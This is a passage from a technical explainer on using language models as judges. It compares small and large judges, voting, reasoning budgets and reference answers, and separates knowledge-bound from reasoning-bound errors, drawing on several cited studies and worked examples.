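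Size was only part of the difference. QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters as Qwen3-32B and uses about the same computation per token, scored 0.356 without voting. A developer limited to models of this size would have gained more by switching to QwQ-32B than by adding any number of votes to Qwen3-32B.

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges across a wider range of sizes and gave all of them the reference. Thirteen worked with both token limits. The other three always reason at length before answering, so they can't produce a verdict in 10 tokens. The Qwen3 family lets us compare each judge's long verdicts with the quick verdicts of the next size up.

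| Judge with up to 8,192 tokens | Accuracy | Next larger judge with 10 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4% | Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | Qwen3-4B | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | Qwen3-8B | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4% | Qwen3-14B | 89.5% |

The larger judge scores higher in every comparison, and it uses less computation unless the smaller one stops reasoning very early. The other families show the same pattern with one exception, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 79.9% with the long limit and Qwen2.5-3B scored 77.7% with quick verdicts.

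These averages combine two opposite effects. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges did better with quick verdicts, while on commonsense and general questions 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Reasoning can help a lot even when the judge has the reference. It raised Qwen3-4B from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to.

The losses on mathematics may reflect the scoring as well as the judges, because a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. A judge that reasons for longer has more opportunity to find a bad step in such a solution, and if it rejects the solution, that counts as a mistake. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* examined 90 solutions that had the right final answer but that the 7-billion-parameter judge had faulted. In about 44% of them, the step it had flagged really was wrong.

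Reasoning looked more valuable when Laddha and colleagues had judges rate the quality of 80 conversations from 1 to 5. They measured how closely each judge's ratings correlated with those of two much larger models, with 120 and 397 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.21 for Phi-4 and 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Even the best small judge only partly reproduced the larger models' ratings. A high correlation shows agreement with the larger models, including on any ratings they got wrong.

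### Combining different weak judges

A developer who can't run a large judge may be able to run several small ones, but shared mistakes limit how much a panel can improve accuracy. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible panels of three from their top five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, and required three times as many verdicts.

Giving every judge an equal vote wastes whatever a developer knows about their reliability. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) presents Weaver, a method that gives more weight to the better judges. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy largely from the pattern of agreement among them, which reduces the need for human labels. It then combines their scores to choose among a policy's answers. The main difficulty is working out whether a judge that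 often disagrees with the others is wrong or the others share a mistake.

DeepSeek-GRM uses a related idea to weigh votes from a single judge. The researchers trained a second 27-billion-parameter model to predict whether a critique had led to the right verdict, then kept only the half of the votes it rated highest. This raised the RewardBench score with 32 votes from 88.5 to 90.4. With only 8 votes, the filtered score was 89.8, higher than the score from the 671-billion-parameter judge's single verdict. If the second model processes about as many tokens as the first, the 8 filtered votes still use around 12 times as much computation as the large judge's verdict. Filtering is nevertheless useful to a developer who already has the small judge, because 8 filtered votes scored higher than 32 unfiltered ones.

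Filtering, which can only choose among the opinions the judge produces, also helped on PPE Correctness, raising the 32-vote score from 60.4% to 63.2%. That is still below the 66.7% of the simple scoring model that writes nothing.

### Exchange rates between training and thinking

Before language models could reason at length, researchers were already measuring how far computation when a model is used can replace training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained agents of different sizes to play Hex and let them search ahead for different amounts of time. Agents with more training needed less search to play equally well, and the two traded off at a fairly steady rate over a wide range.

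Games are a favourable case because their rules specify exactly which moves are possible and who has won. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, asked the same question about mathematics problems. A small language model with extra computation could outperform a much larger one on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, a larger model was usually the better use of computation. They used the extra computation to produce and revise answers, and the judge, a process reward model, scored those answers without reasoning.

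Later experiments on judges don't show a steady rate like the one Jones found. How much extra votes help depends heavily on how the judge was trained. Averaged over four benchmarks, 8 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues also built a more conventional judge from the same base model and trained it in a similar way to pick the better answer. It gained only 0.6 points from 8 votes, although the two judges' single-vote scores were less than a point apart. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM gained 1.5 points from 8 votes, so this training made its extra votes more useful as well as its individual verdicts more accurate.

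A developer pays for training once but for thinking with every verdict, so the cheaper choice depends on how many verdicts the judge will give. If a better-trained judge costs *F* more to train and saves *s* per verdict, it becomes cheaper after *F*/*s* verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM-27B took about 35 hours to train on 128 GPUs, or roughly 4,500 GPU-hours. If that training saved one GPU-second per verdict, the savings would equal the training time after about 16 million verdicts. A company that scores answers throughout reinforcement learning might reach that number, but a team that grades a few thousand answers a month would not.

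Developers often choose between published models that someone else has paid to train, so they pay only to run them. In that case, the larger judge has an advantage whenever the smaller one needs many votes to match it.

The table below orders the main comparisons by how much extra computation the smaller judge used. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each ratio is the smaller judge's computation divided by the larger judge's, assuming calls of equal length. Best-of-N ratios include the policy's computation.

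| Smaller judge and budget | Larger judge and budget | Compute ratio | Result (smaller vs larger) | Reference shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reasoning judge, best of 8 answers | 72B process reward model, best of 64 | Probably well below 1 | 50.1 vs 50.6 | No |
| 32B reasoning judge, best of 8 answers | 72B process reward model, best of 64 | About 1, depending on lengths | 52.0 vs 50.6 | No |
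| R1-Distill-7B, 8 votes on ProcessBench | R1-Distill-32B, one reading | 1.75 | 60.9 vs 75.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B before reinforcement learning, 8 votes on RewardBench | DeepSeek-GRM-671B, one verdict | 6 | 85.3 vs 88.4 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, up to 8,192 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 10 tokens | Up to 9 with a 500-token prompt | 87.8% vs 89.0% | Yes |
| R1-Distill-7B, about 60 calls on ProcessBench | R1-Distill-32B, one reading | 13 | 73.7 vs 75.5 | No |
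| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes on RewardBench | DeepSeek-GRM-671B, one verdict | 23 | 88.5 vs 88.4 | No |
| R1-Distill-32B, about 60 calls on ProcessBench | 72B process reward model, one reading | About 90 with the invented lengths above | 82.8 vs 78.3 | No |
| Qwen3-32B, 3 votes per requirement | GLM-4.6, one verdict per requirement | Unknown | 0.298 vs 0.422 | No, but a checklist |

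## Errors of knowledge and errors of reasoning

In many of these comparisons, the small judge gained a few points from extra thinking and then stopped improving. One reason is that only some of its mistakes come from too little reasoning, while others come from missing facts. A developer who can tell these apart knows whether a larger thinking budget is worth paying for.

### A railway station and a hundred squares

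Suppose a policy answers that a small provincial railway station opened on 14 March 1887, and the judge has no reference answer. If the judge learned the date in training, it can confirm or reject the answer. Otherwise, it can still calculate that 14 March 1887 was a Monday and catch an answer that called it a Sunday, but it can't calculate whether the station opened on the 14th or the 21st. Accepting the wrong date would be a knowledge-bound error.

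Suppose the policy claims that the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 338,450. The correct total is 338,350, but a judge that checks only briefly may accept the claim because the total is about the right size. This is a reasoning-bound error, because the judge can work out the correct total. It can use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6 or, without the formula, add the squares one by one. If it gets one addition in a thousand wrong, it will get the whole sum right about nine times in ten. Since the mistakes fall in different places each time, a vote over a few attempts will nearly always give the right total.

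The formula is a fact too, but the judge can derive it or do without it. It can't derive the date.

Some errors are harder to classify because the judge has stored the relevant fact but fails to recall it. Such an error isn't knowledge-bound, since the fact isn't missing. If longer thinking would have retrieved the fact, the error is reasoning-bound, even though it looks exactly like ignorance from the outside. If no amount of thinking would retrieve it, neither term quite fits, though for the developer the result is the same as if the fact were missing.

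### The information limit

If a judge has no access to outside sources, its verdict depends only on the question, the answer, its own parameters and the random choices it makes as it writes. Thinking can therefore only bring out what these already contain. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) prove a version of this for models that answer questions from memory in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*.

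Their proof concerns *arbitrary facts*, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody could infer from the question or from other facts. Each question *c* has a finite set of possible answers. The correct one, *A*, is equally likely to be any of them, and knowing the answer to one question gives no help with another. Training may leave some information about *A* in the model *M*. The model then produces a transcript *T*, which can be one long chain of reasoning or many separate attempts, and the final answer *R* depends only on the question and the transcript. Any information about *A* therefore has to travel along the chain

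*A* → *M* → *T* → *R*.

By a standard result called the *data-processing inequality*, no link in such a chain can carry more information about *A* than the link before it:

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*).

Here *I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) is the *mutual information* between *A* and *R*, or how much seeing *R* reduces uncertainty about *A* for someone who already knows the question. The limit on the right depends only on what the model retained from training, so it stays the same however long the transcript gets.

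Zhao and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate. With *m* equally likely answers, the model is wrong with a probability of at least

1 − (*I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*.

If the judge knows the year in which the station opened but has no information about the day, *m* is 365 and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 88%. (A blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is rather loose.)

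We can learn little about judging from this formula, because a verdict has only two possible values and a judge can often be right by luck. But the inequality still implies that a judge with no information about the date will accept wrong dates as often as correct ones, provided the wording of the answer gives nothing away. If it accepts 70% of the correct dates, it will also accept 70% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50% at any thinking budget.

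In practice, the wording of a wrong answer often contains clues that it is wrong. The policy may hedge, cite a source with an implausible title, or contradict itself two paragraphs later. Longer thinking can help the judge notice these clues, so the judge may do better than chance on facts it has never seen. There are fewer clues when the policy writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones.

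The limit doesn't apply to the sum of squares, because anyone who understands the question has all the information needed to calculate the total. The same is true of theorems, which follow from definitions and axioms. But the opening date depends on what happened in 1887, and the judge can learn it only from its training data or from material it is given.

Even so, the judge can't prove every theorem. A proof may require a longer search than any developer would pay for, or an idea that the judge never has. Zhao and colleagues call a question *compute-limited* when the model has enough information but hasn't yet made full use of it, and *information-limited* when the model has too little. More thinking can help with compute-limited questions, though how much they need is a separate question.

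### How judges grade questions they cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) sorted judges' verdicts by whether the judge could answer the question itself. They collected 1,200 answers by six models to 200 questions. Forty questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, an older chatbot test, and 160 were new questions about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each answer using a human-written reference, and the researchers dropped the cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

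Five of the six models then served as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five. The score is *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>o</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often the judge agreed with the analysts and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If half the answers are correct and the judge accepts half of them, a kappa of 0.2 means agreement on 60% of answers and a kappa of 0.7 means agreement on 85%.

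| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions the judges themselves had got wrong than on those they had got right. Phi-4 was barely better than chance on the questions it had got wrong. The fifth judge, Yi-1.5-34B, was about equally poor on both groups. With a human-written reference, the gap between the two groups mostly disappeared.

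A good reference could also make up for a much weaker judge. Across all the single answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.63 with the human reference, while GPT-4o scored 0.48 with no reference and 0.52 with one it had written itself. The result was less clear when the judges had to pick the better of two answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.56 with the human reference, ahead of GPT-4o with no reference (0.47) but behind GPT-4o with its own reference (0.64).

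A judge can think longer by writing its own reference answer before grading. When the five judges compared pairs, this raised agreement for all of them on questions they could answer, with GPT-4o going from 0.51 to 0.78. On questions they couldn't answer, agreement fell, with GPT-4o going from 0.28 to 0.14. Each drop is within the margin of error, but all five judges showed one. As with voting, the extra work seems to have strengthened whichever way the judge already leaned. The judges' scores on single answers don't show this pattern, so it may be specific to comparing pairs.

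References were useful mainly because they were correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement was 0.69 when the reference was human-written and 0.61 when it was GPT-4o's own answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references supplied with their MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 because of a dropped minus sign.

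All five judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions like these. But the small judges that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 had the same trouble with science questions they mostly couldn't solve. Neither experiment shows why the judges couldn't answer the questions. Krumdick and colleagues designed most of their business questions to require both financial knowledge and calculation, so a judge could have failed at either.

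### Telling the two kinds of error apart

The quickest test is to show the judge the reference. If its verdict is still wrong, it probably has trouble comparing two answers. If the verdict becomes right, the reference supplied something the judge lacked, which may have been a fact or a calculation. For example, a reference that gives 338,350 will correct a judge that had not done the addition. A more informative test supplies only the missing fact and leaves the rest to the judge. For the chemistry question, that fact might be a property of the compound, with no hint about which option is right.

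A judge may also reach a correct verdict only because it accepts whatever reference it is given. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong references, the judges rejected most of the correct answers. Occasionally a judge detected the error and overruled the reference, but a judge that had learned something false could overrule a correct reference in the same way.

Another test is to let the judge look the fact up. Zhao and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which depend on information that is hard to find. With a search tool, more thinking raised the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. We would expect this if the obstacle was missing information.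 But the page a judge finds may contain the whole solution as well as the missing fact, or may help the judge recall something it had already stored. If the search fails, the judge may have searched badly.

A developer can also have the judge attempt the question many times. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so a judge that succeeds only 3% of the time still has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A hundred failures are therefore a strong sign that the judge can't find the answer in that many attempts, but the developer still can't tell whether the judge lacks a fact or the reasoning is too hard for it.

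A judge can pass this test by luck. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, so the test needs open questions with many possible answers. Even a pass that isn't luck may not help much with grading. A judge that finds the right date in 3 attempts out of 100 has some information about it, but usually can't identify the 3 correct attempts.

The last test is to see whether repeated verdicts settle on the wrong answer. If twenty verdicts agree on it, noise isn't the cause. The judge may lack a fact, have learned something false, make the same reasoning error each time, or have a bias, such as Gemma-3-12B's bias toward whichever text came first. Missing knowledge doesn't always produce agreement, because the verdicts of a judge that lacks the relevant fact may vary. Repeated verdicts show whether voting will help but little about why the judge is wrong.

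A developer can get a clearer answer by combining the tests on a set of items that the judge gets wrong: supplying the relevant facts alone, raising the thinking budget alone, and then doing both.

| What corrects the verdict | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The facts alone | Missing knowledge |
| The larger budget alone | Too little reasoning |
| Either one | A fact that the judge had stored but not recalled |
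| Only both together | A missing fact and too little reasoning |
| Neither | A bias, or reasoning beyond the judge at this budget |

A single item can land in the wrong row by chance, so the counts over many items mean more than any one result.

### Does longer thinking help with facts?

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without tools. They made the models think longer by changing a setting or, for some openly available models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Accuracy barely changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their reasoning budget rose from 256 tokens to 1,024. The 256-token budget had often cut their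 reasoning short, and raising the budget again to 2,048 brought no further gain.

Longer thinking had a bigger effect on whether a model answered at all. The researchers told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. On SimpleQA, the share of questions gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points at higher effort, and 95% of its new mistakes were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one example, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, became fairly sure of the date, and gave it as its answer, which was wrong. Grok-3 mini made fewer mistakes with more thinking, but about 93% of the mistakes it avoided on SimpleQA were on questions it now declined to answer.

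A judge that has to accept or reject can't decline to give a verdict. If its reasoning follows the same course as gpt-oss-20b's, it may become more confident in a verdict that is no more accurate. That would be a problem for a developer who sends only the judge's uncertain cases to a human.

Other experiments have found that thinking does help with facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Nearly all the questions required only a single fact. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. There was no sign that reasoning helped more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so it seems to have improved the models' recall rather than helped them break questions down.

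Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons for this. One is that the model does more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from switching to reasoning mode. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit grew with the length of the filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then shrank.

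The other reason is that generating related facts helps the model recall the right one. The researchers extracted the facts the model generated while reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@*k*. But the model can also generate false facts, and when it did, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

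Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before a key name or date. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply the missing piece in more than half of its gradable attempts, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed after it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without the passage, two of them in reverse. (For example, a model may know where a band first played but fail to name the band when given the venue.)

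Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that didn't appear to be stored. Some of the facts in this second group that were recovered may have been inferred from other facts or guessed by luck, and others may have been stored after all. The information limit predicts roughly this pattern.

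The two groups of results are compatible because they compare different amounts of thinking. Gekhman and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues compared no thinking with some, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared some with more. Zhao and colleagues note that switching thinking on can help. The early tokens probably bring up most of the stored facts the model can reach, and later ones find few more. This fits with Gemini's gains stopping after 1,024 tokens and filler becoming less useful beyond 2,048. The measures also differ, since a model gets credit under pass@*k* for a right answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts, whereas Zhao and colleagues scored single answers.

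Better training may move the point at which thinking stops helping. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics. Reasoning models learn largely from mathematics and code, so they may not retrieve stored facts as well as they could. The paper finds that reinforcement learning can improve this retrieval.

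In these experiments the models were answering questions, not grading a policy's answers. A judge sees a proposed answer, and recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had stored but only 74% of reverse ones. When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. A judge may therefore confirm a fact it couldn't have recalled. However, a multiple-choice question always includes the correct answer, while a judge may see only a plausible wrong one.

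### Knowledge and model size

Thinking can recover only what a judge has stored, and small models store much less. Calderon and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on facts from Wikipedia. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, had not stored and could not work out 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98%. A 1-billion-parameter judge grading one of these frontier models would thus lack more than four in five of the facts that the policy has stored, and extra thinking would still leave it guessing about most of them.

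Recall didn't improve as steadily with size. Larger Gemma models stored more facts but also had more that they couldn't recall, up to 40% without thinking and 33% with it. Even the frontier models failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts after thinking.

The facts in this test come from Wikipedia, which model developers use heavily in training. Small judges probably do worse on material that appears in few public sources, such as a company's internal rules. Even within Wikipedia, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall only 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 and 20.1 points. A large judge has usually stored an obscure fact, so it can gain a lot from thinking about it. Gemma3-4B had a much wider gap in storage between popular and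 rare facts, so a judge of that size often has no stored copy of an obscure fact to recall.

Gekhman and colleagues found that less capable models gained more from reasoning, but they measured the gain relative to each model's score without reasoning, which makes improvements from a low starting point look large. Their smallest model also had 32 billion parameters. The result suggests that a mid-sized model can have a good deal of knowledge that it doesn't use, but it is weak evidence about a judge with 1 or 4 billion parameters.

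### When one missing fact spoils sound reasoning

Many questions need both facts and reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues asked how a company should account under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard, for telephones it leases for two years. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, which comes to $21,000, or $875 a month. Nine months of the lease fall in the first financial year, so the expense for that year is $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, so it records the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense.

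A patient judge can check all of this arithmetic. But the method is right only because the standard allows simpler accounting for low-value assets. The standard also allows it for leases of 12 months or less. A judge that remembers only the 12-month rule will conclude that a two-year lease doesn't qualify, and will reject a correct answer through valid reasoning. More thinking will help if it brings the low-value rule to mind, but otherwise it will only lengthen the judge's justification for the wrong verdict.

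Suppose a policy recommends 10 milligrams of a hypothetical drug per kilogram of body weight for a 60-kilogram patient with kidney disease. The judge confirms that the total is 600 milligrams and that the units are right. But if it doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need half the usual dose, it will approve an overdose, and repeating the multiplication won't reveal the problem.

The risk of missing a necessary fact grows with the number of facts a verdict requires. If a verdict requires five facts and a judge has an independent 90% chance of knowing each, the judge knows all five only 59% of the time. At 97% per fact, the figure is 86%. A modest difference in knowledge can therefore lead to a large difference between judges on questions that require many facts, however well both reason.

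Legal questions often combine several rules with their exceptions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, where the examiners had expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the exam work, its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. The examiners also found the models imprecise at interpreting even formulaic statutes, so missing knowledge was probably only part of the problem.

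A judge can make such errors easier to find by listing the facts its verdict depends on. A lawyer who reads "this verdict assumes that the appeal deadline is ten days" can check the deadline without reading the rest of the reasoning. The list won't include a rule the judge never learned, such as the lower dose for kidney patients, so someone who knows the subject still has to check for omissions.

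## How problem difficulty and a stronger policy change the judge's task

A judge's mistakes depend on what it grades, as well as on what it knows and how long it thinks. A developer who has tested a judge on the current policy therefore can't assume the results will hold for the next one.

### Fifteen models grading one another

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both a policy and a judge. The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. The last group includes GPQA-Diamond, the science questions on which Chen and colleagues tested their small judges.

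Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its average success rate across the models, so a score of 0.2 means that a fifth of the attempts succeeded. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current frontier models would find many of the hard problems easy.

Each judge then graded up to eight answers per problem from each policy, half of them correct where possible. The judge had no reference and wrote out some reasoning before accepting or rejecting each answer.

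### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems. The share of wrong answers they rejected did not change consistently with difficulty.

This is probably because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, as in Chen and colleagues' model. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five differently colored balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the color that Alice moved. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, counted only one of the six balls as a match, which would give 1/6, but it arrived at 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

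The researchers used another model to look for such mistakes in a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained an error in its own solution. Many of these errors are probably reasoning-bound, since a judge that counted the balls again could have found the second one.

On the hardest language questions, judges did worse than a coin flip. This can happen when a judge that compares answers always gets the question wrong. With three options, it rejects every correct answer but only half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

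### Why a stronger policy's errors are harder to catch

In all three subjects, nearly all the judges caught fewer of the policies' errors as the policies became stronger. For example, Qwen2.5-72B caught far fewer of Qwen3-32B's mathematical errors than of Llama-3.1-8B's. The judges' acceptance of correct answers was already high and rose only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each policy. Because the problems were the same, the difference came from the errors and not from strong policies failing on harder problems.

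In one of their examples, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (probability 1/36) or both pick odd primes (probability 25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the odd sums and concluded that the probability was 100%. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction, calculated the correct probability of 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but made no other mistake and answered 25/36. The judge called this solution "logically sound and mathematically accurate" and accepted it.

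So the judge could solve the problem, and did when an obvious contradiction prompted it to. When the solution read smoothly, it followed the policy's reasoning instead. More thinking would help here if the judge used it to list the cases itself, but not if it only rechecked that 5 × 5 is 25.

Across 98,782 wrong answers, the stronger policies made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or failing to give a final answer. A judge that relies on these errors to spot wrong answers has fewer of them to find as policies improve.

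### Where a more capable judge helps

Balanced accuracy, averaged over all problems, rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to solve them. This average combines quite different patterns, shown here for mathematics.

| Problems | Average success rate of the 15 models | Effect of a more capable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Balanced accuracy levels off at around 65% |
| Medium | 40–50% | Balanced accuracy rises steadily |
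| Easy | 80–90% | Balanced accuracy rises steadily, then sharply once the judge solves about 90% |

On one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neither was good enough at these problems for the difference to matter. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem can evidently still miss a subtle mistake in a solution it is judging.

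The researchers also used judges as filters, keeping only the answers a judge accepted. With a strong policy, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference, because neither raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by more than about 10 points. A small judge can match a large one because both miss the policy's errors. Filtering helped weaker policies more. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

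### What extended reasoning changed

Most of these judges wrote only a short explanation, so the researchers repeated parts of the study with two judges that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking modes. These two also accepted more correct answers on easier problems but, unlike the others, rejected more wrong answers on easier problems in all three subjects.

This makes sense if longer reasoning helps a judge solve the problem reliably itself. On an easy problem, the judge will usually reach the right answer and can detect when the policy's answer differs. On a hard problem, it may reason for thousands of tokens and still be wrong.

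Both thinking judges still caught a smaller share of errors as the policy improved, but their decline appears gentler than that of the ordinary judges. In the published charts, the thinking judges' rates fall to middling values, while the ordinary judges' rates fall to low ones. Longer reasoning therefore didn't remove all of the difficulty of grading stronger policies, but two models from one family are too few to establish how much it removes.

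Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before grading and, in a separate test, to check the solution step by step, but in both tests it still caught fewer of the stronger policies' errors. In the first test, its prompt already included the policy's answer, so its attempt was not independent.

### Fewer wrong answers, but more of them accepted

Whether a stronger policy makes the judge's failures more serious depends on what the developer counts. Suppose one policy is right 60% of the time and the judge catches 80% of its errors, while a stronger policy is right 90% of the time but the judge catches only 40% of its errors. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from both policies. These invented rates give the following results for 1,000 answers from each policy.

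| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 of 400 | 60 of 100 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| Share of errors that pass | 20% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy | 86% | 85% |
| Judge's balanced accuracy | 85% | 65% |

Someone who uses the accepted answers is better off with the stronger policy, because about 7% of them are wrong instead of 13%. But a developer who relies on the judge to find rare but serious failures is worse off, because the judge now accepts three in five wrong answers. The judge's overall accuracy barely changes, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem.

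A rejection is also weaker evidence that an answer is wrong when the policy is stronger. Of the 380 answers that the judge rejects from the weaker policy, 320 are wrong. Of the 130 it rejects from the stronger policy, 40 are wrong, so a human who reviews the stronger policy's rejections will mostly be reading correct answers.

The first comparison may be too optimistic, because developers tend to give stronger policies harder work. If the stronger policy is right only 60% of the time on its new tasks and the judge still catches 40% of its errors, then out of 1,000 answers the judge accepts 780, of which 240 (31%) are wrong.

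The judge also can't make up for this by becoming stricter. The stronger policy is right 90% of the time, so catching another 10% of its errors removes 10 wrong answers per 1,000, but rejecting another 10% of its correct answers discards 90 good ones. Extra thinking has to help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes the judge reject more answers, it will do harm.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

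Developers also use judges to estimate how often a policy is right. In the example, the weaker policy is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, but the judge accepts 62% and 87% of their answers, so the measured improvement is 25 points instead of 30.

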